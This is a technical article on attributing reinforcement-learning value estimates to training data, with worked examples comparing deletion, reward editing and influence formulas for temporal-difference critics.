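# Training-Data Attribution for Value Functions Learned by Temporal Difference

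## Bootstrapped critics and what data attribution asks

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act from experience. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward, and the agent gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Many agents contain a critic, a learned function that estimates how much reward the agent will collect. Training-data attribution, which developed around image classifiers and language models, traces a trained model's behaviour back to the examples that shaped it. For a critic, this means finding the recorded experiences behind one of its estimates. Attribution is harder for a critic than for a classifier because a critic usually learns in large part from its own earlier estimates.

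### Values, and where their labels come from

A state s describes the situation the agent uses to choose an action, such as a robot's position and speed or a patient's vital signs. The agent's policy π gives the probability of each action a in each state. A transition is one recorded step, consisting of a state, an action, a reward r and the next state s′. A trajectory is the ordered sequence of transitions in one episode.

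The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards to come, with later ones scaled down:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only the immediate reward counts, and at 1 all rewards count equally. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, note that any value below 1 keeps the sum of discounted rewards finite in tasks that never end, if the rewards are bounded.

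The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows π. Its companion Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a and follows π from then on. Both satisfy a consistency condition, the Bellman equation, under which the value of a state equals the expected reward of the next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads:

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

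A critic is an approximation of V or Q learned from data. The term comes from actor-critic methods, where the critic's estimates guide updates to a separately represented policy, the actor, but the term can be used for any learned value function.

Monte Carlo regression is the simplest way to train a critic. The learner waits until an episode ends, computes the return that followed each visited state, and fits a function to these returns. This is ordinary supervised learning, with states as inputs and observed returns as labels, and the labels never change once the episode is recorded.

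Temporal-difference (TD) learning does not wait for the end of the episode. After a single transition it already has a reward and an estimate for the next state, and it moves the old estimate toward their sum. The basic version, TD(0), makes this update:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here α is a small step size. r + γV(s′) is called the bootstrapped target because it uses one estimate to build another, and the whole bracket is the TD error, usually written δ. Gammelli and colleagues describe the choice between the two methods as a trade-off between bias and variance. An observed return is an unbiased label, but it depends on chance events at every later step in the episode. A bootstrapped target depends on fewer chance events but includes any error in V(s′).

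The choice between Monte Carlo regression and TD(0) can change which episodes affect a state's value. Suppose the record holds ten episodes. One starts in state A, moves to state B with reward 0, and ends there with reward 0. The other nine start in B; eight end with reward 1 and one with reward 0. Without discounting, both methods put V(B) at 0.8. Monte Carlo regression gives V(A) = 0, because the only episode through A had a return of 0. TD(0), run over the ten episodes until its values settle, gives V(A) = 0.8, because A led to B. Deleting one of the eight rewarded episodes lowers V(B) to 7/9, or about 0.78. The Monte Carlo value of A stays at 0, but the TD value of A falls with V(B), even though the deleted episode never visited A.

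### How practitioners train critics

Few real problems allow a table with one entry per state, so practitioners use a function V(s; θ) with parameters θ, usually a neural network. Regression on a label y reduces the squared error ½[y − V(s; θ)]² by steps of the form

θ ← θ + α[y − V(s; θ)]∇V(s; θ)

where ∇ stands for the gradient, the vector of derivatives with respect to θ. In TD learning the label is y = r + γV(s′; θ), which itself depends on θ. The true gradient of the squared error would take account of that, and the update would end in ∇V(s; θ) − γ∇V(s′; θ). TD learning leaves out the second term and treats the target as a constant while differentiating. Hence the name semi-gradient.

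Because of this omission, TD learning does not in general descend any loss function. If it settles, it settles at the TD fixed point, the parameters at which the updates over the data sum to zero:

Σ δᵢ∇V(sᵢ; θ) = 0

Chen and Maguluri (2026), in *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms*, place TD learning in a family of methods for solving fixed-point equations from noisy samples. Stochastic gradient descent also belongs to this family, since minimising a convex function means finding where its gradient is zero. Supervised learning is the special case in which the equation comes from a loss.

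TD(0) converges for a fixed policy and a table of values. With neural networks and data from another policy, it can be unstable or diverge, partly because every update also shifts the targets. The usual remedy is a target network, a copy of the critic with lagging parameters that supplies V(s′) or Q(s′, a′) in the target. Mnih and colleagues proposed it in 2013, and most deep reinforcement learning algorithms now use one. Target networks do not guarantee stability, however. *Bridging the Gap Between Target Networks and Functional Regularization* (Piché, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) analyses critics that are linear in their parameters and splits the update into the plain TD(0) step and an extra term that depends on the gap between the current and lagging parameters. That term normally keeps the critic near its older copy, but under some combinations of features and data it pushes the critic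 away. The paper proves that training with a target network can diverge where TD(0) alone would converge. Target networks matter for attribution because the labels at any moment come from an earlier version of the critic, which earlier data shaped.

Many algorithms also keep a replay buffer, a store of past transitions from which the learner draws small random batches. A single transition may be used in dozens of updates or in none. The buffer typically mixes data from many past versions of the policy, so the learner evaluates or improves one policy with data from others. This is called off-policy learning, whereas on-policy learning uses only data from the current policy.

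Off-policy evaluation (OPE) is the task of estimating the value of one policy from data that a different policy collected, for instance the value of a proposed treatment rule from the records of what doctors actually did. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) does it by repeated regression. As Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, set it out for a policy that picks one definite action π(s) in each state, each round goes as follows:

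- For every transition in the dataset, compute the label y = r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), with Q taken from the previous round.
- Fit a new Q to these labels by ordinary supervised regression on the pairs (s, a).
- Repeat, and at the end average Q(s, π(s)) over the initial states to obtain the estimated value of the policy.

If the first Q is zero everywhere, the first round learns immediate rewards, the second learns values over two steps, and so on. The labels change only between rounds.

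FQE is offline, meaning the dataset is complete before learning starts and the learner never acts. Online learning alternates between collecting data with the current policy and updating on that data, so each update influences what the next batch contains.

### Why anyone asks this of a critic

A critic outputs only a number, so a wrong estimate looks the same as a right one. Gottesman and colleagues wanted clinicians to be able to check an estimate of a treatment policy's value, so they identified the transitions whose removal would change it most and asked whether those records were representative of the data or were outliers or measurement errors. They tried this on intensive-care records of patients with acute low blood pressure. Another reason to trace a value back to its data is to understand behaviour. If an agent keeps heading for a state that looks worthless to an observer, some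 reward made that state look valuable, perhaps one many steps later and in a different episode, and an engineer would want to find that reward.

### Leaving one item out

The standard question in data attribution is how a model's output would differ if one training item had been absent. The direct way to answer it is to delete the item, retrain from scratch and compare the outputs. The difference is the leave-one-out effect. Measuring it requires a full retraining for every item, which is feasible only for small models, so most of the field consists of ways to estimate it, or something like it, with less computation.

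*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) gives each training item a weight, with 1 for normal training and 0 for removal, and treats the model's output as a function of all the weights. Leave-one-out sets a single weight to 0. An influence function takes the slope at the point where every weight is 1 and extrapolates linearly.

The influence function comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it to modern machine learning. Let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise the average loss L over n training items, and give one item z a little extra weight ε. At the new minimum the gradient of the reweighted loss is still zero:

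(1/n)Σ∇L(zᵢ, θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε, at ε = 0, shows how the minimum moves:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n. For any output f(θ) that one wants to explain, the estimated leave-one-out effect is therefore

f(without z) − f(with z) ≈ (1/n)∇f(θ̂)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

The item's gradient measures how strongly the item pulls on the parameters. The inverse Hessian measures how far they move in response, which depends on how tightly the other items constrain them in that direction. ∇f picks out the part of that movement that affects the output in question. Under a squared loss, an item that the model already fits exactly has zero gradient, so the formula assigns it no influence.

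The derivation assumes that the parameters minimise the loss and that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex. When these conditions hold, the estimate is good. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on images of handwritten digits and picked a test image that it misclassified. They then took the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on that test image, removed them one at a time, and retrained after each removal. The predicted changes in the test loss closely matched the actual ones. They also avoided building H, which is far too large for a neural network, by computing only its products with vectors.

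### Following the training run

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, took another route and credited each item with what happened on the steps that used it. A gradient step on item z with step size η moves the parameters by −η∇L(z, θ). To first order, an output f then falls by η∇f · ∇L(z, θ). Their score, TracIn, adds these amounts up over training:

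TracIn(z) = Σₜ (ηₜ/b) ∇f(θₜ) · ∇L(z, θₜ)

The sum runs over the steps t whose batch contained z, and b is the batch size. In the original method f is the loss on a test example, so a positive score marks an item that lowered that loss. When f is a predicted value, a positive score instead marks an item that pushed the value down. Few people store the parameters at every step, so the practical version sums over a few saved checkpoints, as if training had used every item once between consecutive checkpoints.

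The first-order approximation is fairly safe. On a small digit classifier, Pruthi and colleagues compared the predicted and actual loss changes step by step and found a correlation of 0.978. Their main test was more indirect. They mislabelled 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos, and ranked all the training images by each image's influence on its own loss. The first fifth of the TracIn ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than 50% for influence functions, with both methods restricted to the network's last layer. This shows that TracIn is useful for cleaning data, but not that its scores predict the effect of retraining without an item.

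TracIn explains how the output changed between the start and end of training, so its scores don't have to predict the effect of deleting a record. The scores and the deletion effects can differ when the data contain near-copies. Deleting one of two identical items may change nothing, and Pruthi and colleagues count that against leave-one-out because the pair together clearly mattered. But zero is the right answer for someone who wants to know whether deleting that one record would change the model.

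### Scoring the scores

A common test of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the procedure. The tester retrains the model on random subsets of the training data and records the output of interest for each subset. The tester also predicts each output by adding up the attribution scores of the items in the subset. LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and recorded outputs. A value of 1 means that the method ranked the subsets correctly, and a value near 0 means that it ranked them about as well as chance. Because LDS depends only on rank, a method can do well even if its attribution scores are on an arbitrary scale.

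Adding up scores assumes that the effects of items are additive. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) explains that influence functions make the same approximation. Near-duplicates make it less accurate here too, because additive scores for a group count them more than once, as *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes.

### Where the methods stand, and what they take for granted

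Data attribution has since grown beyond these origins, and *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) sorts current work into four families. One descends from influence functions and another from tracing training runs. A third uses cooperative game theory to average an item's contribution over many subsets. The last trains auxiliary models or samples subsets to approximate the effect of retraining.

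None of these methods has proved best. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that neural networks usually violate the assumptions behind influence functions, and tests under controlled conditions whether the scores still recover the properties they should. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reviews conflicting results for language models: BM25, a keyword-matching formula from search engines, beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) examines sources of error in the TracIn family and possible remedies. This work all covers models trained on a fixed set of examples, where the methods should perform best.

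A critic is a worse fit, because the methods rest on assumptions that reinforcement learning often breaks:

- Fixed labels. Reweighting one item leaves the labels of all the others alone. Bootstrapped targets are outputs of the critic, so they shift when it does.
- A fixed dataset. Removing one item leaves the other items in place. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, stress that this fails online, where each record also affects which data the agent collects next.
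- A loss that training has minimised. The influence function starts from a zero gradient and uses the Hessian of that loss, whereas a TD critic has at best a fixed point. TracIn does not need this assumption, since it follows the steps that training actually took.

How many of these conditions hold depends on the critic. Monte Carlo regression on logged episodes is supervised learning, and it satisfies all of them if the model is simple enough to train to its minimum. FQE keeps the dataset fixed and minimises a loss in each round, but its labels change between rounds. A critic that learns by TD from its own agent's experience satisfies none of the conditions.

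## Choosing the question: what to remove and what to measure

The question "Which data caused this value?" has several correct answers, and these can involve different records. A dataset of four transitions is enough to show this and is easy to check by hand.

### A chain of three states

An agent passes through the states s₁, s₂ and s₃ in that order, and then the episode ends. The discount is 0.9, and the log holds four transitions:

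- a: from s₁ to s₂, reward 0
- b: from s₂ to s₃, reward 0
- c: from s₃ to the end, reward 1
- d: from s₃ to the end, reward 0

The critic is a table with one entry per state. Every entry starts at 0, and TD(0) runs over the log until the values converge, so a state with no data keeps the value 0. At the TD fixed point, each entry equals the average bootstrapped target of the transitions that leave its state. Transitions c and d give V(s₃) = 0.5, so V(s₂) = 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and V(s₁) = 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405.

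Suppose an engineer wants to know which data produced the 0.405. The obvious approach is to compute leave-one-out effects. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, traces this measure back to the statisticians Cook and Weisberg, who called it case deletion in 1982. Deleting each transition in turn and refitting the table gives:

| Deleted transition | V(s₃) | V(s₂) | V(s₁) | Change in V(s₁) |
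|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.405 | |
| a | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 | −0.405 |
| b | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.405 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.405 |
| d | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | +0.405 |

Every row is right, but the changes do not add up to the value being explained. Deleting a, b or c alone removes the whole 0.405, so the three losses sum to 1.215, three times that value. Deleting all three together removes no more than deleting one, because the estimate at s₁ needs every link between s₁ and the reward. When Gottesman and colleagues evaluated treatment policies, they often found sequences like this one, in which removing any single transition had the same effect as removing the entire sequence. They used this to save experts' time, since a clinician who reviews one transition has in effect reviewed the rest.

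Single deletions can also understate the combined influence of data, even when no examples are near-copies. The effects of deleting c and d separately sum to zero, but deleting both leaves s₃ without data and changes V(s₁) to 0.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, does produce shares that add up. It averages the effect of adding an item over every possible order of the items. In the chain it gives a, b and c about 0.169 each and d about −0.101, which sum to 0.405. It requires a separate fit for every subset of the data, which means 16 fits for four transitions and more than a million for twenty. It still gives equal credit to c, which carried the reward, and to a and b, which only led there.

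### Deleting a transition or editing its reward

A critic gets two kinds of information from a transition: where the action led and what reward came with it. Deleting the transition removes both. With a critic, one can also intervene more narrowly by keeping the transition and changing only its reward, usually to zero.

In the chain, setting c's reward to zero lowers V(s₁) by 0.405. The other rewards are already zero, so editing them changes nothing, and the contributions sum exactly to the value. Reward editing therefore attributes the whole estimate to c, whereas deletion assigned equal contributions to a, b and c.

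The sum is exact because, for a fixed policy, values are linear in rewards. One way to see this is the successor representation, a matrix M that holds, for each state, the expected discounted number of future visits to every other state. As *Successor Representation Active Inference* (2022) explains, fixing the policy removes the max operator (the choice of the best action) from the Bellman equation, which leaves

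V = Mr

where r lists the expected reward in each state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the practical benefit: once M is known, the value function for any other reward function follows without new learning. In the chain, the row of M for s₁ is (1, 0.9, 0.81) and the average rewards are (0, 0, 0.5), so V(s₁) = 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.405. Editing a reward changes r and leaves M alone. Deleting a transition can change M too: without a, the critic has no route from s₁ to anywhere. Gottesman and colleagues prove a similar linear formula for a version of FQE that averages over neighbouring transitions, where each estimated value is a weighted sum of the recorded rewards.

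The weights in that sum are another possible answer. They measure sensitivity, or how much V(s₁) would change if a recorded reward rose by 1. In the chain they are 1 for a, 0.9 for b, and 0.405 for both c and d. *Variable Resolution Discretization in Optimal Control* (Munos and Moore, 2002) defines influence similarly, as the extent to which changes in one state affect the value function at others, and uses it to decide where a grid over the state space needs finer cells. A contribution is the weight times the reward actually received, so d contributes nothing because its reward was 0, even though it has the same weight as c.

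Linearity fails when the policy can change in response to the edit. Suppose s₁ offers a second action that ends the episode with a reward of 0.3, and the critic learns the value of the best action. V(s₁) is still 0.405, the larger of 0.405 and 0.3. Zeroing c's reward now lowers it by only 0.105, because the exit becomes the better choice. Zeroing the exit's reward alone changes nothing, and zeroing both lowers it by 0.405, so the effects of the separate edits no longer sum to the value.

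Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, applied both interventions to agents that learn by Q-learning, a TD method whose target uses the best action in the next state. They logged every update to the agent's table, then replayed the log in order from the same starting table, recomputing each target from the replayed values. The replay either skipped the "bad experiences" (updates with a safety or task event, such as a collision) or kept them without the event's penalty. Because the log and the starting table are the same, the result is exact for a tabular agent.

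The control case was FrozenLake, a small grid in which falling through a hole ends the episode with reward 0. FrozenLake has no penalties, so removing them changed nothing. Skipping the falls changed the preferred action in one state and cut the success rate over 200 trial runs from 11.0% to 7.5%. The falls affected the agent only by ending the episode.

In one example, a simulated car steered left and braked where it could have driven straight on. In training episode 435, driving straight from the same state had taken it off the road. With that record in the log, the Q-value of braking exceeded that of driving straight by 6.14. Skipping the record changed the difference to −1.49, so the car would have driven straight on. Keeping the record without its penalty left a difference of 0.48, so the car would still have braked. The penalty therefore accounted for 5.66 of the total change of 7.63,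 and the rest of the transition (its ordinary reward and the end of the episode) for 1.97.

Removing a penalty can do more damage than removing the whole record. On one stage of the driving course, a loop of road, the original trained car reached the goal from all 40 test starts, the car without the bad experiences from 27, and the car that kept them without their penalties from only 9. Irfan and colleagues suggest that an update without its penalty still credits the dangerous action with the ordinary reward for making progress, so the action can come to look attractive. But they trained each stage only once and did not compare against removing an equal number of ordinary updates, so part of the drop may reflect how much of the log they edited.

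These results also show that the sign of a transition's reward is a poor predictor of the sign of its influence. A crash with a negative reward can support a good policy. In the chain, a, b and d all have reward 0, but deleting a or b lowers V(s₁) and deleting d raises it.

Deleting all the data for a state or action leaves it at its initial value, so the effect of deleting its only record depends as much on that value as on the record. The chain's values start at 0, the lowest its rewards allow, so missing data lower the estimate. If they started at 1, deleting a would raise V(s₁) from 0.405 to 1. Irfan and colleagues saw this problem in CliffWalking, a grid where every step has a negative reward. When they skipped the falls, the Q-value of stepping right from the start, straight over the cliff, stayed at its initial 0.00 instead of reaching −109.17, and the agent kept falling until time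 ran out.

### Three choices that define an attribution

Deletion and reward editing are ways of changing the data. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, argues that papers in this area often describe different questions in similar language, and that they usually disagree about the counterfactual, not the quality of the estimates. Rege separates three choices: the unit of attribution, what happens to later data after the change, and the quantity measured. None of these determines the others, and a method is incomplete until it specifies all three.

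The unit of attribution can be as small as a single occurrence, meaning one record in one particular minibatch, as in *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026). Rege also prefers occurrences, because the same record affects a learner differently at different stages of training. Gottesman and colleagues instead remove a transition from the dataset altogether.

In practice, the unit removed often has to be larger than a single experience. In preliminary tests on neural-network agents, Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that a single experience had a negligible effect on performance, so in *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?* they measured groups of 5,000. For Irfan and colleagues, whose agent stored its values in a table, removing or neutralising one bad experience was enough to change 25 of the 47 driving decisions they explained. Many of those decisions may have been near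 ties, which are easy to change. A table also confines each update to one entry, whereas a network spreads it over shared parameters.

Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, wanted to find the smallest set of trajectories whose absence would change an agent's action. Searching for that set is feasible only in very small problems, so they grouped similar trajectories into clusters and removed one cluster at a time. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that a long trajectory can contain several behaviours, and attribute actions to shorter behavioural segments instead. Sometimes the estimator determines the unit to remove. Importance sampling, a family of off-policy estimators that reweight observed returns, mostly takes whole trajectories as input, so Gottesman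 and colleagues compute influence for whole trajectories when they use it.

When an agent collects its own data, an analyst can either hold the later data fixed (the replay counterfactual) or let the changed agent gather new data (the recollection counterfactual). The two can give different answers, except with an offline dataset, where they are the same.

The main methods fit on these axes as follows:

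| Work | What it removes or edits | Later data | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottesman and colleagues | one transition | same dataset | Q at one state and action, or the estimated policy value |
| Deshmukh and colleagues | a cluster of trajectories | same dataset | the action chosen in a state |
| Hiraoka and colleagues | a group of 5,000 experiences | same replay buffer | TD error, Q-value, return, or error in Q |
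| Irfan and colleagues | logged updates, or only their penalties | same log | the preferred action, or how often the agent reaches its goal |
| Hu and colleagues | one record from the latest batch | none beyond the current round | the probability of an action, or a stand-in for return |
| Liu and colleagues | one use of one record | collected afresh | a stand-in for the final policy's return |

The axes take the learning algorithm as given, but influence also depends on it. Gottesman and colleagues applied three importance-sampling estimators to the same simulated cancer records, and the five most influential trajectories were different for each. An attribution made for one critic therefore does not carry over to another trained on the same log with a different algorithm.

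### Which quantity to measure

For a critic, the four main candidates for what to measure are the value at one state, the estimated value of the whole policy, the TD error, and the return the agent actually earns. The chain gives a different ranking of the data for each.

**The value at one state** is the quantity used so far. It suits questions about a particular estimate. For V(s₁), it makes a, b and c equally important.

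**The estimated policy value** is an average over the states where episodes begin. If half of all episodes start in s₁ and half in s₃, the estimate is (0.405 + 0.5)/2 = 0.4525. Deleting c reduces it to 0, but deleting a or b lowers it by only 0.2025, because episodes that start in s₃ never use either one. Gottesman and colleagues call the effect on the value of one state and action an individual influence, and its average over the initial states the total influence. A record can therefore have a large effect on the estimated value of one patient's state and almost none on that of the treatment policy.

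**The TD error** measures how well the critic fits its own targets. In the chain it is 0 for a and b, 0.5 for c and −0.5 for d, so the squared errors sum to 0.5. Deleting c or d brings the sum to 0, and deleting a or b leaves it unchanged. By this measure a and b have no influence, although V(s₁) collapses without either of them. The TD error can also be small when the values are wrong. Without c, the critic fits the remaining data perfectly but gives every state the value 0. The TD error is more useful for checking an attribution method. Hiraoka and colleagues used it because training on an experience should lower the TD error on that same experience, so the right sign is known in advance.

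Most users of an agent care about its **actual return**, which can stay the same when the critic's values change. The chain as first described offers no choices, so no deletion affects the agent's return. If we add the 0.3 exit at s₁ and assume that s₃ really gives a reward of 1 half the time, deleting a, b or c makes the agent take the exit, which lowers its expected return by 0.105. Deleting d doubles the critic's value for the chain but doesn't change what the agent does.

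Return is also the hardest of the four to measure. Hu and colleagues give two reasons: the states on which to test a policy depend on the policy itself, and the returns of individual episodes vary so much that influence estimates become noisy. They replace return with a surrogate,

f(θ) = E[log π(a | s; θ) · Â(s, a)]

The average is over states and actions from a fixed reference policy. Â estimates the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the reference policy's average in that state. The surrogate rises when the policy becomes more likely to take better-than-average actions. Its drawback for studying a critic is that the advantages usually come from the critic's own values, so if those values are wrong, the surrogate can rise when the policy shifts toward the wrong actions.

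A sample's measured effect also depends on when it is measured. Liu and colleagues followed individual samples from LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, over increasing numbers of training rounds. Some looked harmful soon after the update but helped in the long run, while others showed the reverse. Measuring too early also overrated experience from late in an episode.

Hiraoka and colleagues also measured how experiences affected the gap between a critic's Q-values and the returns that followed, relative to the size of those returns. The experiences that worsened this gap differed from those that lowered the return. Those that worsened the gap tended to come from early in training, while some of those that lowered the return showed the simulated robot stumbling or falling.

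### Matching the choices to the purpose

An engineer who wants to know why an agent heads for an apparently worthless state needs reward editing, which shows where the value came from. In the chain, it identifies c. Deletion shows what the estimate depends on, so it would also return every transition on the way to c. In a long episode, that could be hundreds of transitions, all with the same score.

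A clinician who wants to know whether an estimate is trustworthy needs to see how it changes when transitions are deleted. Suppose b is a recording error and s₂ does not lead to s₃. Then V(s₁) is wrong, but reward editing does not reveal the error, because b's reward is 0 and so b gets no share of the value. For example, one of the suspicious transitions that Gottesman and colleagues found in intensive-care records came from treatments logged one time step too late, which is an error in the recorded actions, not the rewards.

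Explaining a choice between two actions calls for both interventions, as in the driving example, and for measuring the difference between the two Q-values. Deleting the record shows whether the choice depended on the event, and editing its reward shows whether the penalty alone was decisive. Common purposes and the choices that suit them:

| Purpose | What to change | Later data | What to measure |
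|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether an off-policy estimate rests on a few doubtful records | Delete single transitions | same dataset | estimated policy value |
| Find the rewards that make a state look valuable | Set single rewards to zero, with the policy fixed | same dataset | V at that state |
| Explain why the agent prefers one action to another | Delete small groups of records, then edit only their rewards | same log | difference between the two Q-values |
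| Find experience that makes the critic inaccurate | Delete groups of experiences | same buffer | gap between Q and observed return |
| Decide which experience to discard during training | Delete records or groups | collected afresh, where affordable | actual return, or a surrogate |

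## How bootstrapped targets change the influence formula

For V(s₁) in the three-state chain, the influence function from supervised learning gives all four transitions a score of zero, although deleting any one of them changes the value by 0.405. Most of this error comes from assuming that the labels are fixed. Without that assumption, the steps of the derivation are the same, but the resulting matrix is different.

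### Reweighting one transition

Take a linear critic V(s) = fᵀw, where the vector f holds the features of state s and w holds the parameters. A table is the special case in which f has a 1 in the state's own position and 0 elsewhere. Let f′ be the features of the next state, with f′ = 0 when the episode ends. At the TD fixed point the updates sum to zero:

Σ fᵢ(rᵢ + γf′ᵢᵀw − fᵢᵀw) = 0

Collecting the terms in w gives a system of linear equations:

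Cw = b, where C = Σ fᵢ(fᵢ − γf′ᵢ)ᵀ and b = Σ rᵢfᵢ

Now give transition j the weight 1 + ε and leave the others at 1. The fixed point moves to the w that satisfies

b − Cw + ε δⱼ(w)fⱼ = 0

where δⱼ is the TD error of transition j. Differentiating at ε = 0 gives the fixed-point influence:

dw/dε = C⁻¹fⱼδⱼ

The effect on the value of a state s is f(s)ᵀC⁻¹fⱼδⱼ. Deleting the transition means ε = −1, so the first-order estimate of the deletion effect is −f(s)ᵀC⁻¹fⱼδⱼ. No factor of 1/n appears because the weights multiply the terms of a sum, not an average.

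The frozen-target influence treats each target as a fixed label equal to rᵢ + γf′ᵢᵀw. The fixed point then looks like the solution of an ordinary least-squares problem with Hessian A = Σ fᵢfᵢᵀ, and the formula becomes A⁻¹fⱼδⱼ. Only the matrix differs from the previous formula. The frozen-target formula correctly predicts the effect of changing one transition's weight and running a single regression on the saved final targets, but not the effect of running TD learning again with the changed weight.

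In the chain, with γ = 0.9, the two matrices are:

| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, row s₁ | 1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| C, row s₂ | 0 | 1 | −0.9 |
| C, row s₃ | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A, row s₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, row s₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, row s₃ | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The resulting influences on V(s₁), V(s₂) and V(s₃), in that order, are:

| Transition | TD error | Frozen-target influence | Fixed-point influence |
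|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| b | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| c | 0.5 | 0, 0, 0.25 | 0.2025, 0.225, 0.25 |
| d | −0.5 | 0, 0, −0.25 | −0.2025, −0.225, −0.25 |

The two formulas agree at s₃, where both targets are plain rewards. They part at s₂ and s₁, whose targets contain V(s₃).

The chain is small enough to check the corrected numbers directly. If c has weight u, then V(s₁) = 0.81u/(u + 1), which has slope 0.2025 at u = 1. The first-order estimate of the effect of deleting c is therefore −0.2025. This is half the true change of −0.405, because c is half of the data at s₃ and the curve steepens as u falls. With 100 transitions out of s₃ instead of two, the estimate would be too small in magnitude by only 1%.

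To score a whole dataset's influence on one value V(s), we can solve Cᵀu = f(s) once, without inverting C, and then compute (uᵀfⱼ)δⱼ for each transition. For s₁, the solution is u = (1, 0.9, 0.405), whose entries are the reward sensitivities found earlier for the chain. A transition's fixed-point influence is therefore its reward sensitivity times its TD error.

### Why C is not a Hessian

A Hessian is symmetric because the order of differentiation does not matter. C is not symmetric, since in the chain its entry in row s₁ and column s₂ is −0.9, while its entry in row s₂ and column s₁ is 0. C is therefore not the Hessian of any function, so the TD update cannot be the gradient of a loss. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) reaches the same conclusion for TD(0) with linear critics in general.

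In least squares, a label at one input affects the prediction at a second input as strongly as a label at the second affects the prediction at the first. In the chain, data at s₃ change V(s₁), but data at s₁ cannot change V(s₃), because values propagate backwards from later states to earlier ones. The matrix must be asymmetric to represent this one-way influence.

TD descends no loss, with one exception. *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies* (2018) proves that TD follows a gradient when the policy is reversible, which implies among other things that the agent can undo any move with some probability. The loss is then the Dirichlet norm of the error, which compares the slopes of the true and estimated value functions rather than their heights. *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (2020) extends the idea to other policies, for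 which the average update has the same component toward the fixed point as a gradient step on a quadratic but can also have a sideways component. Neither result justifies the frozen-target formula. Even for a reversible policy, the Hessian of the loss corresponds to C, not A. Tasks with terminal states, such as the chain or a robot that can fall over, are also not reversible.

The point at which linear TD settles does minimise something, even though the route to it follows no gradient. *Online Off-policy Prediction* (2018) identifies it as the minimum of the mean-squared projected Bellman error, which measures how much of the Bellman error the features can express. On a fixed dataset this error is proportional to

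(b − Cw)ᵀA⁻¹(b − Cw)

The standard influence function still does not apply, because it requires a loss that is a sum of one term per transition, and this expression multiplies sums over the whole dataset together. Differentiating the full expression with respect to a transition's weight gives C⁻¹fⱼδⱼ again.

Bellman residual minimisation, a different way to train a critic, does have a suitable loss. It minimises Σ(rᵢ + γf′ᵢᵀw − fᵢᵀw)², with the target free to move during the minimisation. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (Lobo, Singh and colleagues, 2024) applies the standard Hessian formula to this loss and uses the scores to choose which recorded states to corrupt. Changing 3% to 5% of the states shifted the estimated value by more than 340% in a simulated HIV-treatment task. This shows how sensitive the estimates are, but it is weaker evidence that the scores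 rank transitions well. In the HIV and cancer simulators, corrupting randomly chosen transitions did nearly as much damage, with the influence scores still setting the size and direction of each change.

Their formula is correct for their critic, which minimises the Bellman residual, but not for a TD critic, because the two methods find different values. Suppose a state x leads once to y and once to z, y ends with reward 1, z ends with reward 0, and there is no discounting. TD gives V(x) = 0.5, V(y) = 1 and V(z) = 0. Bellman residual minimisation gives 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25, because it also pulls V(y) and V(z) toward V(x). Data at x therefore influence the value of y, which never happens with tabular TD. The two methods are easy to confuse. For example, Gottesman and colleagues introduce linear FQE as the minimiser of the squared Bellman error, but they hold the target fixed while they minimise,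 so their solution is the TD fixed point.

Ueno, Kawanabe and colleagues (2008), in *A Semiparametric Statistical Approach to Model-Free Policy Evaluation*, explain why the asymmetric equations are preferable. The Bellman equation looks like a linear regression of the reward r on the vector f − γf′, but the random next state affects both the regressor and the noise, so ordinary least squares converges to the wrong answer. Statisticians handle this with an instrumental variable, a quantity that correlates with the regressor but not with the noise, and the current features f meet both conditions. C is the sum of instrument times regressor, and it is asymmetric because the two are different vectors.

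### Influence travels one transition per round

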